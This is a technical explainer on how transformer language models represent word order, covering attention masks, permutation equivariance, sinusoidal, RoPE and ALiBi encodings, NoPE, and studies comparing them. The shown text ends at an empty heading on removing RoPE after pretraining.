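# Word order in causal and bidirectional language models: the attention mask and explicit position encodings

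## Attention masks, position encodings and training objectives

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of vectors into another sequence of the same length. Nearly all large language models use one. For text, each vector starts as the stored embedding of a token (a word or a piece of a word), and the output at each position is used to predict which token belongs there or comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a replacement for recurrent networks, which pick up word order because they process tokens one after another. A transformer processes all positions at once, so it must get word order another way. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) lists two common ways: a mask, which restricts which positions can pass information to one another, and a position encoding,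 which is any explicit signal of position given to the model.

Models that generate text from left to right can get word order from the causal attention mask and usually from a position encoding too, whereas models such as BERT, which predict hidden words from the context on both sides, have only the encoding.

### One attention head on three tokens

Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions. The feed-forward network in each layer acts on every position separately and identically. An attention head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares each query with each key and uses the results to average the values:

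$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The fraction is the softmax, which makes the weights in each row positive and makes them add up to 1. Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing as $d$ increases.

Take the text "dog bites man", with $d = 2$ and invented numbers that keep the arithmetic short:

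| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.98, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| bites | (1.55, 0) | (0, 1) | 20 |
| man | (0, 1.55) | (0, 0) | 40 |

The query of "dog" scores 0.98/√2 = 0.69 against its own key and 0 against the other two. Exponentiated, these are 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the output is 5 + 5 + 10 = 20. This is bidirectional attention: every position can attend to every other, earlier or later. A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The two weight matrices, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it attends to, are

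$$A_{\text{bidirectional}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.60 & 0.20 & 0.20 \\ 0.20 & 0.60 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{causal}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.20 & 0.60 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix}$$

The three entries above the diagonal become zero, and the remaining entries in each row are scaled up to sum to 1. The bottom row doesn't change, because no word follows "man". The outputs change from 20, 18 and 22 to 10, 12.5 and 22.

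Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the forbidden scores to −∞ before the softmax, since $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The placing matters. As the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out, deleting entries after the softmax leaves the later tokens in the denominator. In the example, the row for "bites" would be 0.60, 0.20 and 0, and the missing 0.20 would be a trace of the word that the mask was supposed to hide. (The textbook's own formula multiplies the scores by the mask, which is a slip: the −∞ has to be added.)

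### Permutation equivariance and the residual stream

Now give the same head "man bites dog", still with no position encoding. Queries, keys and values depend only on the token, so every pair of words has the score it had before. Under bidirectional attention the outputs are 22 for "man", 18 for "bites" and 20 for "dog", which are the old numbers in the new order. This property is permutation equivariance: reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. With $X$ for the matrix of input vectors and $P$ for a matrix that shuffles its rows,

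$$f(PX) = P\,f(X).$$

Permutation *invariance* is the stricter condition $f(PX) = f(X)$, where reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged. Some papers write "invariant" for both invariance and equivariance. The whole sequence of outputs is equivariant, while the output at one token is invariant to reordering the *other* tokens. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) shows by induction over the layers that stacking them does not change this. Its theorem is stated for any transformer without a positional signal, but it holds only when there is no causal mask.

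With the mask on, "man bites dog" gives 40, 30 and 20. The output at "bites" is 30 when the man comes first, compared with 12.5 when the dog does, so word order affects the output without any position encoding. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits Tsai and colleagues (2019) with showing that causal attention is not equivariant. After a single masked layer, the output at the final position still doesn't depend on the order of the words before it. It takes a second layer to carry the difference at "bites" forward to that position.

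A real layer runs several heads side by side (eight in the original model, each working with 64 dimensions out of 512) and adds their results to the vector that was already at that position:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a^{(h)}_{ij}\, W_h\, x_j$$

Here $W_h$ combines the value and output matrices of head $h$. The feed-forward network adds its own output in the same way. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, to which every layer adds. A signal added at the input can persist through many layers, and all later layers can use what one layer computes. A designer can therefore add a position signal to the stream at the start, or the network can compute one and add it partway through.

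### Position encodings at the input and inside the scores

An absolute encoding is a vector $p_i$ for each position index, which the model adds to the token's vector before the first layer. In the learned version the $p_i$ are parameters like any others. Training fixes a maximum length $L$, and there is no vector for position $L + 1$. The sinusoidal version computes them from a formula:

$$p_{i,2t} = \sin\!\left(i/10000^{2t/d}\right), \qquad p_{i,2t+1} = \cos\!\left(i/10000^{2t/d}\right)$$

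where $d$ is now the width of the token vector and $t$ numbers its pairs of dimensions. The pairs behave like the hands of a clock, some turning fast and some slowly, so that together they identify a position that no single hand could. Moving along by a fixed number of tokens rotates each hand by a fixed angle, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make it easy to learn to attend by relative distance. They found nearly identical results from learned and sinusoidal encodings.

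Because the position vectors are added at the input, they affect the queries, keys and values. The score between positions $m$ and $n$ becomes $(x_m + p_m)^\top W_q^\top W_k (x_n + p_n)$, which expands into four terms: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. The position-with-position term allows a head to attend to the previous token, for example, regardless of what that token is.

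RoPE, the rotary encoding, adds nothing to the token vectors. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, began from a requirement: the score should depend on the two word vectors and on the distance between them, and on nothing else about position. In two dimensions rotation meets it. Turn the query at position $m$ through the angle $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ through $n\theta$. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them; rotation leaves the lengths alone and changes the angle by $(n - m)\theta$. Shift both tokens a hundred places along and the score is the same. For longer vectors RoPE splits the dimensions into pairs and gives each pair its own speed, $\theta_t = 10000^{-2(t-1)/d}$, from one radian per token down to roughly a ten-thousandth of that. Writing $R_m$ for the whole set of rotations at position $m$,

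$$(R_m q_m)^\top (R_n k_n) = q_m^\top R_{n-m}\, k_n.$$

A key two places to the left and a key two places to the right produce opposite rotations, so RoPE distinguishes direction as well as distance. Su and colleagues show that an upper bound on the attention score shrinks as tokens move apart, though they claim that the score itself decays. A head can still score a distant token above a near one under this bound.

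ALiBi is simpler still. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract from each score a penalty that grows linearly with distance:

$$\text{softmax}\big(q_i K^\top + m \cdot [-(i-1), \ldots, -2, -1, 0]\big)$$

The slope $m$ differs between heads and stays fixed throughout training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. At slope 1/2, a key four tokens back loses 2 points of score, which divides its weight by about 7.4 relative to an otherwise equal key at the current position. At slope 1/256, the same key loses only 0.016 points, which barely changes its weight. The formula covers only keys at or before position $i$ because Press and colleagues designed it for causal models. In bidirectional attention, penalising plain distance would reduce the scores of keys equally far to the left and right by the same amount, so the encoding would not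 distinguish the two directions.

RoPE, ALiBi and the T5 bias all act in every layer and change only the attention scores. The T5 bias is a relative of ALiBi that learns one adjustment for each distance, or for each range of distances when they are long. Press and colleagues note that none of the three puts position into the values, so what an attention layer adds to the residual stream contains no explicit position information. Position still affects how much each word contributes. They suspected that keeping position out of the values helps on texts longer than those in training. Their sinusoidal model, trained on 512 tokens, improved with up to about 20 extra tokens and started to get worse after 50, while their RoPE model kept improving up to about 200. A transformer trained without any position encoding is called NoPE.

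### Three training objectives

In next-token prediction, the model estimates the probability of each token from the tokens before it, and the loss is the sum of $-\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$ over the text. The causal mask restricts each prediction to its own left context, so the model can make $L$ separate predictions in one pass over a sequence of $L$ tokens.

Masked language modelling replaces a fixed fraction of the tokens with a placeholder, [MASK], and trains the model to recover the originals from the remaining tokens on both sides. BERT, which uses bidirectional attention, is the standard example. Despite the shared name, the [MASK] token is unrelated to the causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones.

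Masked diffusion takes the same exercise and varies the fraction. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced a model named LLaDA, each training text gets a random masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, every token turns into [MASK] with probability $t$, and the loss counts only the hidden tokens. In the notation of Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, with $z_t$ for the partly hidden text,

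$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\!\left[-\frac{1}{t}\, \ln p_\theta(x \mid z_t)\right].$$

That is BERT's loss averaged over all masking rates, with the factor $1/t$ correcting for how much of the text is masked. Training at every rate lets the model generate text. It starts from a sequence of only [MASK] tokens, predicts them all, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind from scratch on 12 trillion tokens with fully bidirectional attention.

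Particular training objectives are usually paired with particular attention masks, but the two are separate choices. Ordinary next-token training is useless under bidirectional attention because the model can see the next token and only has to copy it. A model can learn to fill in [MASK] tokens under a causal mask, but this wastes the context to the right. Other patterns fall in between, such as block diffusion, which generates blocks from left to right and refines the tokens inside each block in parallel. Kuleshov and colleagues describe block diffusion as the mainstream way to generate text of variable length. In the same survey, they stress that diffusion is a method for training and sampling and does not dictate an architecture.

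The position encoding is a third choice, independent of the mask and the training objective. According to *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends LLaDA to images, LLaDA largely uses the architecture of Meta's left-to-right model LLaMA3 without the causal mask, and both use RoPE. Comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the mask, because the training objective also changed. Much of the evidence about word order has the same problem.

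### Loss, perplexity and probes

Papers report how well a model predicts text as a loss in nats, the average of $-\ln p$ per token, or as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to that loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average loss is the same as for a uniform guess among 20 tokens. Small differences in nats are easy to underestimate, because a difference of 0.01 changes perplexity by about 1 per cent. Press and colleagues trained two models on 3,072-token sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model with sinusoidal position encodings reached a perplexity of 18.67 and the model with ALiBi reached 17.60, a difference of 0.06 nats, or about 6 per cent of perplexity.

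Perplexities are directly comparable only between models that share a tokenizer and an objective. BERT's loss measures how well it predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, a task whose difficulty depends on how many words are hidden, and it does not give the probability of a text. A masked diffusion model does assign a probability to a text, but its loss is only an upper bound on the true negative log-likelihood, so the reported perplexity may be worse than the model's actual perplexity. Perplexity is also an imprecise measure of how well a model uses word order, since a model can predict many tokens quite well from which words are nearby, regardless of their order.

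To find out whether a model represents position internally, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes an internal vector and predicts, for example, the index of the token it came from. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the information in a form the probe can extract. Showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention, such as altering the vector and checking whether the model's predictions change. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a linear probe misses anything encoded nonlinearly. The interpretation also depends on the position encoding. Absolute encodings give the model position directly, so a probe should be able to recover it from the lower layers. If a probe recovers position from a NoPE model, the network must have computed it, unless the probe is relying on words that tend to open a document.

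### The disagreement

Vaswani and colleagues held that a model with no recurrence or convolution must have position information injected into it. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, replies that this is wrong for causal models with more than one layer, which can tell reordered texts apart through the mask alone. Telling them apart is a weak requirement, though, and the results Irie cites are mixed. A 2019 study of his own found that language models trained on books improved without sinusoidal encodings, while Haviv and colleagues (2022) and Scao and colleagues (2022) found slight losses. He also grants that relative encodings often help in practice. One dispute is therefore whether the mask makes encodings unnecessary or is a substitute that is good enough to train on but worse than explicit positions. Nobody doubts that bidirectional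 models need encodings, since without them a text is a bag of words, a record of only which words occur and how often. The dispute about these models is why they fail in the way they do after training, and in particular whether the missing causal mask fully explains these failures or the task of filling in hidden tokens also contributes.

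## The case that a causal mask makes position encodings unnecessary

A causal transformer with at least two layers can distinguish a text from its reordering, so Irie argues that it doesn't need a position encoding. He compares it to a recurrent network, which also has access to order and to which it would be odd to add position vectors. Others who hold this view rely on experiments in which models without position encodings predicted text about as well as ordinary models and, on some tasks, performed better on inputs longer than those in training.

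### One layer and two layers

Irie's example gives a causal NoPE model the sequence (a, b, c) and then (b, a, c), with the first two tokens swapped. In the first layer, each position attends to the tokens themselves. In the second, it attends to the outputs of the first layer, and each of those already mixes in the tokens before it. Write $b_{ab}$ for the vector at token b after it has attended to a and b. The sets available to each position are then:

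| Layer and input | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, (a, b, c) | {a} | {a, b} | {a, b, c} |
| Layer 1, (b, a, c) | {b} | {a, b} | {a, b, c} |
| Layer 2, (a, b, c) | {$a_a$} | {$a_a$, $b_{ab}$} | {$a_a$, $b_{ab}$, $c_{abc}$} |
| Layer 2, (b, a, c) | {$b_b$} | {$b_b$, $a_{ab}$} | {$b_b$, $a_{ab}$, $c_{abc}$} |

In layer 1, position 3 has the same query for (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), because the query comes from c. It also attends to the same set of vectors, so the weighted sum is identical. A one-layer model must therefore make the same prediction after both sequences. In layer 2, two of the three vectors available to position 3 differ between the sequences, so the output can differ too.

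The attention head from the "dog bites man" example illustrates this. Under the causal mask, its outputs are 10, 12.5 and 22 for "dog bites man" and 20, 13.3 and 22 for "bites dog man", so the outputs at "man" match. If a second layer averages the three outputs, it gets 14.8 at "man" for the first text and 18.4 for the second.

Irie's diagram lists only the sets, which makes the one-layer model look slightly less capable than it is. At position 2 the sets match but the queries differ, because the token there is b in one sequence and a in the other. A one-layer model can use the current token and a bag of the words before it. It can learn which words tend to follow "bites", but the order of the words before "bites" doesn't affect its prediction.

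The same exception applies to linear attention, a variant that drops the softmax and uses less compute. A linear attention layer can keep a running matrix, $W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, and compute each output as $W_t q_t$. Irie points out that this update only adds to the matrix, even though the layer resembles a recurrent network. The final matrix is therefore the same whatever order the tokens arrived in, so a single layer of linear attention still needs a position encoding.

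Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, had already proved that causal attention is not permutation equivariant. If the mask hides some tokens from a position, then some shuffle moves a hidden token into view, and the output changes. This holds even in a one-layer model, where swapping the first two tokens changes what position 1 attends to. But that model still can't distinguish the two sequences at the last position, where it predicts the next word. Non-equivariance at some position therefore doesn't show that a model can do without encodings.

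Irie replaces it with a stronger property, which he calls being fully position-sensitive: if two inputs differ at position $i$, the outputs differ at $i$ and at every later position. He argues for this from the diagram and gives no formal proof. Strictly, no transformer has the property for every setting of its weights, because a layer whose value matrices are all zero passes nothing along. The example does establish that two layers with suitable weights can tell the orders apart. Only experiments can show whether training finds weights that make good use of this.

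### Language models trained without encodings, 2019 to 2022

The first such language models came from speech recognition. Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*, trained causal models on the text portion of LibriSpeech, about 800 million words, with and without sinusoidal encodings. The models without encodings did better at every depth:

| Layers | Sinusoidal, test perplexity | No encoding, test perplexity |
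|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| 24 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| 42 | 57.7 | 56.8 |

The advantage of omitting encodings shrank from about 0.04 nats at 12 layers to 0.016 at 42. Perplexity on the training text was also lower without encodings, so the models with encodings were not simply overfitting. Irie and colleagues explained the result by saying that the amount of information available to the model grows from left to right, which signals position, and that deeper layers should be able to detect this signal.

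They also looked at where the 24-layer models attend. With sinusoidal encodings, the first layer attends to the last two or three words. Without encodings, it attends mostly to the current token. The second and third layers average over roughly the whole context in both models, layers 4 to 9 concentrate on nearby words, and the higher layers attend to more specific patterns. In a later review, Irie considers the early averaging useful because it brings in all the available context. But if the first layer of the model without encodings mostly copies the current token, the second layer does the mixing that layer 1 does in his example, and the model would start to separate word orders properly only in the third layer.

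These were favourable conditions for NoPE. The sentences averaged 21 words, the models used no context outside the sentence, and NoPE was compared only with the sinusoidal encoding.

Tsai and colleagues' own experiments, from the same year, suggest that the benefit of explicit position encodings depends on which encoding is used. On WikiText-103, their model reached a perplexity of 30.92 without encodings and 30.97 with sinusoidal vectors added at the input, so the sinusoidal encoding did not help. When they instead multiplied a similarity between words by a separate similarity between positions, perplexity fell to 24.28. This improvement of 0.24 nats is far larger than any difference in the LibriSpeech experiment.

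They also tested translation, where a bidirectional encoder reads the source sentence and a causal decoder writes the target. Removing position encodings from the decoder's self-attention alone lowered the BLEU score (overlap with reference translations; higher is better) from 34.71 to 34.49. Removing them everywhere lowered it to 14.47. These results fit the idea that the causal mask substitutes for position encodings in the decoder, while the encoder has no substitute. But the decoder also attends to the encoder's outputs, which still carried position information in the 34.49 model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

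Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, ran a much broader comparison. They trained causal models from scratch with no encoding, learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors or ALiBi, and kept everything else the same. On WikiText-103 they used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters. On the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, they used copies of the GPT-3 design at four sizes, and trained the largest on four sequence lengths. The table gives perplexity on held-out text:

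| Data, parameters, sequence length | NoPE | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, 247M, 512 | 20.97 | 20.42 | 20.16 | 19.71 |
| Pile, 125M, 1,024 | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| Pile, 350M, 1,024 | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| Pile, 760M, 1,024 | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| Pile, 1.3B, 1,024 | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |
| Pile, 1.3B, 256 | 14.98 | 14.94 | 14.84 | 14.65 |
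| Pile, 1.3B, 512 | 13.82 | 13.77 | 13.66 | 13.37 |
| Pile, 1.3B, 2,048 | 12.87 | 12.72 | 12.62 | 12.06 |

At 1.3 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens, a model without encodings is only 0.004 nats worse than one with learned encodings. On WikiText-103 the difference is 0.027 nats, or 0.55 in perplexity. Haviv and colleagues call this modest, and note that five runs of a sinusoidal model on WikiText-103 with different random seeds had differed by up to 0.9 in perplexity. Still, NoPE comes last in all eight rows, which is unlikely to be chance. In their limitations section, they concede that the consistent deficit suggests encodings do help.

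Models without position encodings have a higher loss than models with ALiBi, but the deficit shrinks from 0.105 nats at 125 million parameters to 0.046 at 1.3 billion. Over the same range, the deficit against sinusoidal encodings shrinks from 0.030 to 0.013. The deficit against learned encodings is tiny at every size and shows no trend. Haviv and colleagues expected their findings to hold for still larger models.

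Longer sequences instead widen NoPE's deficit against ALiBi, which triples from 0.022 nats at 256 tokens to 0.065 at 2,048. NoPE trails learned encodings by 0.04 or 0.05 in perplexity up to 1,024 tokens, but by 0.15 at 2,048. Haviv and colleagues describe the gap between NoPE and the two absolute encodings as almost constant, which holds only up to 1,024 tokens. A single data point doesn't establish a trend, but current models work with contexts far longer than 2,048 tokens, so any further widening would matter.

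The Pile runs were also short. Training lasted 10,000 steps of 256,000 tokens, or about 2.6 billion tokens in all, which for the largest model is two tokens per parameter. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, trained models of the same size on 112 billion tokens of filtered web text. They were choosing a design for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, and they cared about performance on tasks more than perplexity. Averaged over 27 tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was:

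| Encoding | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 41.23 |
| RoPE | 41.46 |
| Learned | 41.71 |
| ALiBi | 43.70 |

(Haviv and colleagues report 41.72 for the learned encoding, which differs by rounding at most.) Random guessing would score 33.3, so the whole range is narrow. Switching the training data from web text to the Pile raised the average by about a point, twice the gain from adding learned encodings. Le Scao and colleagues concluded that causal models can use the mask alone, but that ALiBi is clearly better. RoPE, which later became the standard choice, scored only 0.23 points higher than no encoding.

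Irie complains that recent papers credit the result to Haviv and colleagues or to a 2023 study by Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose first drafts did not mention the 2019 work. He traces the idea of conveying position through an asymmetric mask back to Shen and colleagues in 2018.

### The shuffled-prefix test

Low perplexity doesn't show that a NoPE model uses word order, so Haviv and colleagues tested whether their WikiText-103 model does. They took 100 inputs, picked one token at random in each, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured the loss on that token. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11.

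No unit is given for these figures, but they are probably in bits, since the model's perplexity of 20.97 corresponds to 4.4 bits per token, or 3.0 nats. If so, shuffling took the model from effectively choosing among 16 words to choosing among about 2,000.

The test shows that the predictions depend on word order, but it does not measure how much order improves them. Training on intact sentences does not teach a model to predict well from shuffled ones, so part of the rise in loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing order information. A second model trained on shuffled prefixes from the start would give a fairer estimate, because its loss would measure how well the words alone predict the next token.

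Another problem is that the shuffle usually moves a different word into the place just before the target, and the last word is a strong clue to the next. This would make even a one-layer NoPE model predict less accurately, although such a model cannot register the order of any earlier words. Keeping the last word in place and shuffling only the rest would have separated the effect of changing the last word from the effect of reordering the earlier ones. Haviv and colleagues' probes, which recovered each token's approximate index, are better evidence that the model tracks position.

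### Generalising to longer sequences

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) went beyond the claim that NoPE is nearly as good as explicit position encodings. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, they argued that it is better at generalizing to longer inputs. They trained models of about 107 million parameters separately on each of ten tasks and tested them on problems up to twice as long as any in training.

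Two of the tasks were copying a list of words and reversing it. Six involved mathematics or reasoning: addition, evaluating polynomials, sorting, summing digits modulo 10, deciding whether a list contains an even number of ones, and following a chain of variable assignments such as a = −1; b = −a. The last two, SCAN and PCFG, are older benchmarks in which the model turns commands into sequences of actions or symbols. For the tasks they generated themselves, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained on problems of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right. They used 100,000 training examples per task and ran each combination of task and encoding three times with different seeds.

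Nearly all models were close to perfect on lengths seen in training, but their results diverged on longer problems. NoPE had the best average rank over the ten tasks, with the T5 bias close behind. ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE and sinusoidal encodings did poorly. Letting the models write out intermediate steps helped only with addition, so the choice of encoding still mattered.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also looked at which tokens the addition models attended to. Models with NoPE or the T5 bias attended to a mixture of very near and very distant tokens, those with ALiBi favoured near ones, and those with RoPE or sinusoidal encodings spread their attention more evenly. The researchers proved that a NoPE model can in principle construct both absolute and relative positions, and they think it learns relative ones because its attention patterns resemble those of the T5 bias.

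An average rank shows which method won more often but not by how much, and the sequences involved are very short. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), although favorable to NoPE, describes its ability to generalize from length 20 to length 40 as extremely weak, if slightly better than with explicit encodings.

In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, the models with absolute encodings were tested with vectors for higher positions that had not occurred in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that this puts them at a disadvantage which ordinary language-model training avoids, because it covers every position in the context window. When its experiments exposed the models to all the position vectors in training, absolute encodings generalised better than NoPE. The 2023 ranking therefore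 at least partly reflects the effect of untrained position vectors, a problem NoPE avoids because it has no position vectors.

Kazemnejad and colleagues later trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, mostly of computer code, with a context of 1,024 tokens. They then measured perplexity on the final tokens of each file while giving the model more and more of the preceding code. For files of 2,750 to 3,000 tokens the results were:

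| Context given | NoPE | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.67 | 2.74 | 2.61 |
| 1,200 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 3.32 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 2.74 | 156 |
| 1,600 | 3.84 | 3.68 | 507 |
| 1,800 | 41.2 | 13.8 | 675 |

NoPE keeps improving up to 1,400 tokens, by which point RoPE has collapsed. Kazemnejad and colleagues write that NoPE and ALiBi generalise up to 1,800 tokens, but in their own figures both get worse from 1,600, and NoPE's perplexity at 1,800 is about 16 times its value at 1,400. NoPE's advantage over RoPE therefore extends to about a third beyond the training length.

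They saw no significant differences within the training length, although RoPE is slightly ahead, by about 0.02 nats at 1,024 tokens in the files above. When they fine-tuned the three models on the earlier tasks, all performed identically, because the problems were much shorter than the context the models had trained on. NoPE's advantage in these experiments appears only when the input is longer than the training sequences.

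### Larger comparisons since 2025

This evidence is all several years old, and most of it compares NoPE with encodings that few new models use. According to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), open causal models have mostly used RoPE since 2022, though some, such as BLOOM and Falcon, use ALiBi. The important comparison is therefore between NoPE and RoPE, using models trained for longer.

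*RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) compares models that differ only in their position encoding, at 124 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters, all trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens. NoPE becomes more competitive as the models grow, which supports the trend that Haviv and colleagues saw in 2022, but it fails on texts longer than the training context. The methods that extended to longer texts combined NoPE with some form of position encoding.

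The survey lists DeepSeek, LongCat and GLM-5 among recent models that apply RoPE to some dimensions of the queries and keys and leave the rest without position encoding. Kimi K3 goes furthest and uses NoPE in its attention layers, but it also contains KDA layers, which supply position implicitly. KDA is a recurrent form of linear attention in which older content fades as new tokens arrive. Unlike the purely additive version that Irie analysed, it registers order within a single layer. Kimi K3's success is therefore evidence that a large model can do without explicit encodings, but not that the causal mask replaces them.

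The most direct challenge comes from *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), which compares RoPE and NoPE over 16 billion tokens of web text. RoPE had the lower loss throughout training. The paper accepts the theoretical part of Irie's case, that a NoPE transformer can use the mask to encode position and can express the same things as one with encodings. But it argues that a NoPE model is slower to learn attention patterns that depend on position, such as attending to the previous token, because the gradients towards them are much weaker at the start of training.

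## The case that the causal mask is a poor substitute for position encodings

Researchers who consider the mask a poor substitute accept that a causal NoPE model can tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". They object that models learn to use the mask slowly and that its signal fades as texts get longer. The mask also gives no signal for one kind of input.

### Identical inputs

Give a causal transformer the same token at every position, such as "dog dog dog", and add nothing to the token vectors. Every position enters the first layer with the same vector $x$, so a head computes the same value $v = W_v x$ everywhere. Its output at position $i$ is

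$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v = v \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = v,$$

because the attention weights in each row add up to 1. The position $i$ has dropped out. This is true of every head, so the layer adds the same vector to the residual stream at every position. Normalisation and the feed-forward network treat all positions alike, which means that the second layer also starts from identical vectors, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. The model makes the same prediction after three dogs as after three hundred.

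The proof uses only the sum of the weights, so it also covers any encoding that changes only the attention scores. In the example head, "dog" has the value 10. Without an encoding, the third position gives each of the three "dog" tokens a weight of 1/3. ALiBi with a slope of 1/4 changes the weights to 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, and RoPE changes them too, but every weighted average of three tens is ten. The result doesn't apply to absolute encodings, because they make the input vectors differ. It also doesn't apply when every text starts with the same special token, called a BOS token. That token's share of the average shrinks as the text grows, so the average can indicate position.

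Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, turned this into a lower bound on error. Their model has to output its relative position, $i/n$, at each position of a text of length $n$. On a single repeated token, it can only output some constant. The correct answers run from $1/n$ to 1, so the constant misses at least one of them by

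$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

or more. That is 0.45 for ten tokens and approaches 0.5 for long texts. Knowing $n$ in advance doesn't help, and neither does using a different architecture for each length. Even negative attention weights make no difference as long as they add up to 1. The theorem does assume that position enters only through the weights. It excludes models with a distinct first token, with position-dependent values or feed-forward layers, or with attention that sums the values without dividing by the total weight.

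The same paper's main theorem shows that if each token's vector includes $i/n$, one masked attention layer and one feed-forward network can approximate a broad class of left-to-right functions to any accuracy, with the same parameters at every length. But the inputs must vary smoothly, as frequent temperature readings do. Furuya and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring how the largest difference between two input vectors grows with their separation in the sequence. The fitted exponent was between 0.04 and 0.39 for physical recordings, but only 0.011 to 0.013 for text embeddings, where neighbouring words differ about as much as distant ones. The theorem therefore has little bearing on language models. The lower bound needs only a constant sequence, so it does apply to language models that have no distinct first token.

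Defenders of the mask can reply that a BOS token removes the problem and that ordinary text rarely consists of one repeated word. RoPE also fails the test, yet models with RoPE work well, so this failure can't explain any advantage they have over NoPE models. The problem matters more for masked diffusion models, which start generating from a sequence of only [MASK] tokens.

### Weak gradients at the start of training

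To explain why NoPE models are slow to learn position-dependent attention, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* defines a head's positional bias, a measure of how strongly it attends by position:

$$A^c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij} = 0,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and the numbers $c_{ij}$ reward a chosen pattern. To reward attention to the current token, for instance, they are −1/2, −1/2 and 1 at the third position. Uniform weights then score 0 there, and a head that puts all its weight on the current token scores 1. The "man" row of the example head, with weights 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, scores −0.2. The gradient of $A^c$ measures how far a small change in the model's parameters can shift attention towards the pattern.

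If all the tokens are identical, a NoPE head has uniform attention weights whatever its query and key matrices contain, so its positional bias and the gradient of that bias are both zero. The paper argues that even different tokens have similar embeddings at first, because training begins from small random numbers. Nearly equal keys get nearly equal scores, so attention is nearly uniform, and averaging nearly equal values produces nearly equal outputs for the next layer. The paper proves that if the vectors in each prefix initially lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of their average, the positional bias and its gradients stay below a constant times $\varepsilon$ in every layer. The constants don't depend on text length, though in the proof they can grow exponentially with the number of layers. RoPE gives identical keys different scores at different distances, so its positional bias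 has a non-zero gradient from the first step.

Two parts of this theory are weak. On identical tokens, the gradients of the *loss* with respect to queries and keys vanish for both NoPE and RoPE, not only for NoPE as the paper claims. When all the values are equal, the output doesn't depend on the attention weights, so changing the queries and keys cannot change the loss. The vectors for two different words also start far apart, not close together as the theory assumes. In these models, a normalisation step rescales each vector to length $\sqrt{d}$ before attention, as the proof assumes, and small independent random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they are far apart once rescaled.

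The measurements don't rely on that premise. At initialisation, the gradients towards attending to the current or previous token were far smaller in NoPE models than in RoPE models, and the difference grew with depth. This supports the claim that NoPE models start slowly, but doesn't show how long the disadvantage lasts.

### Removing RoPE after pretraining

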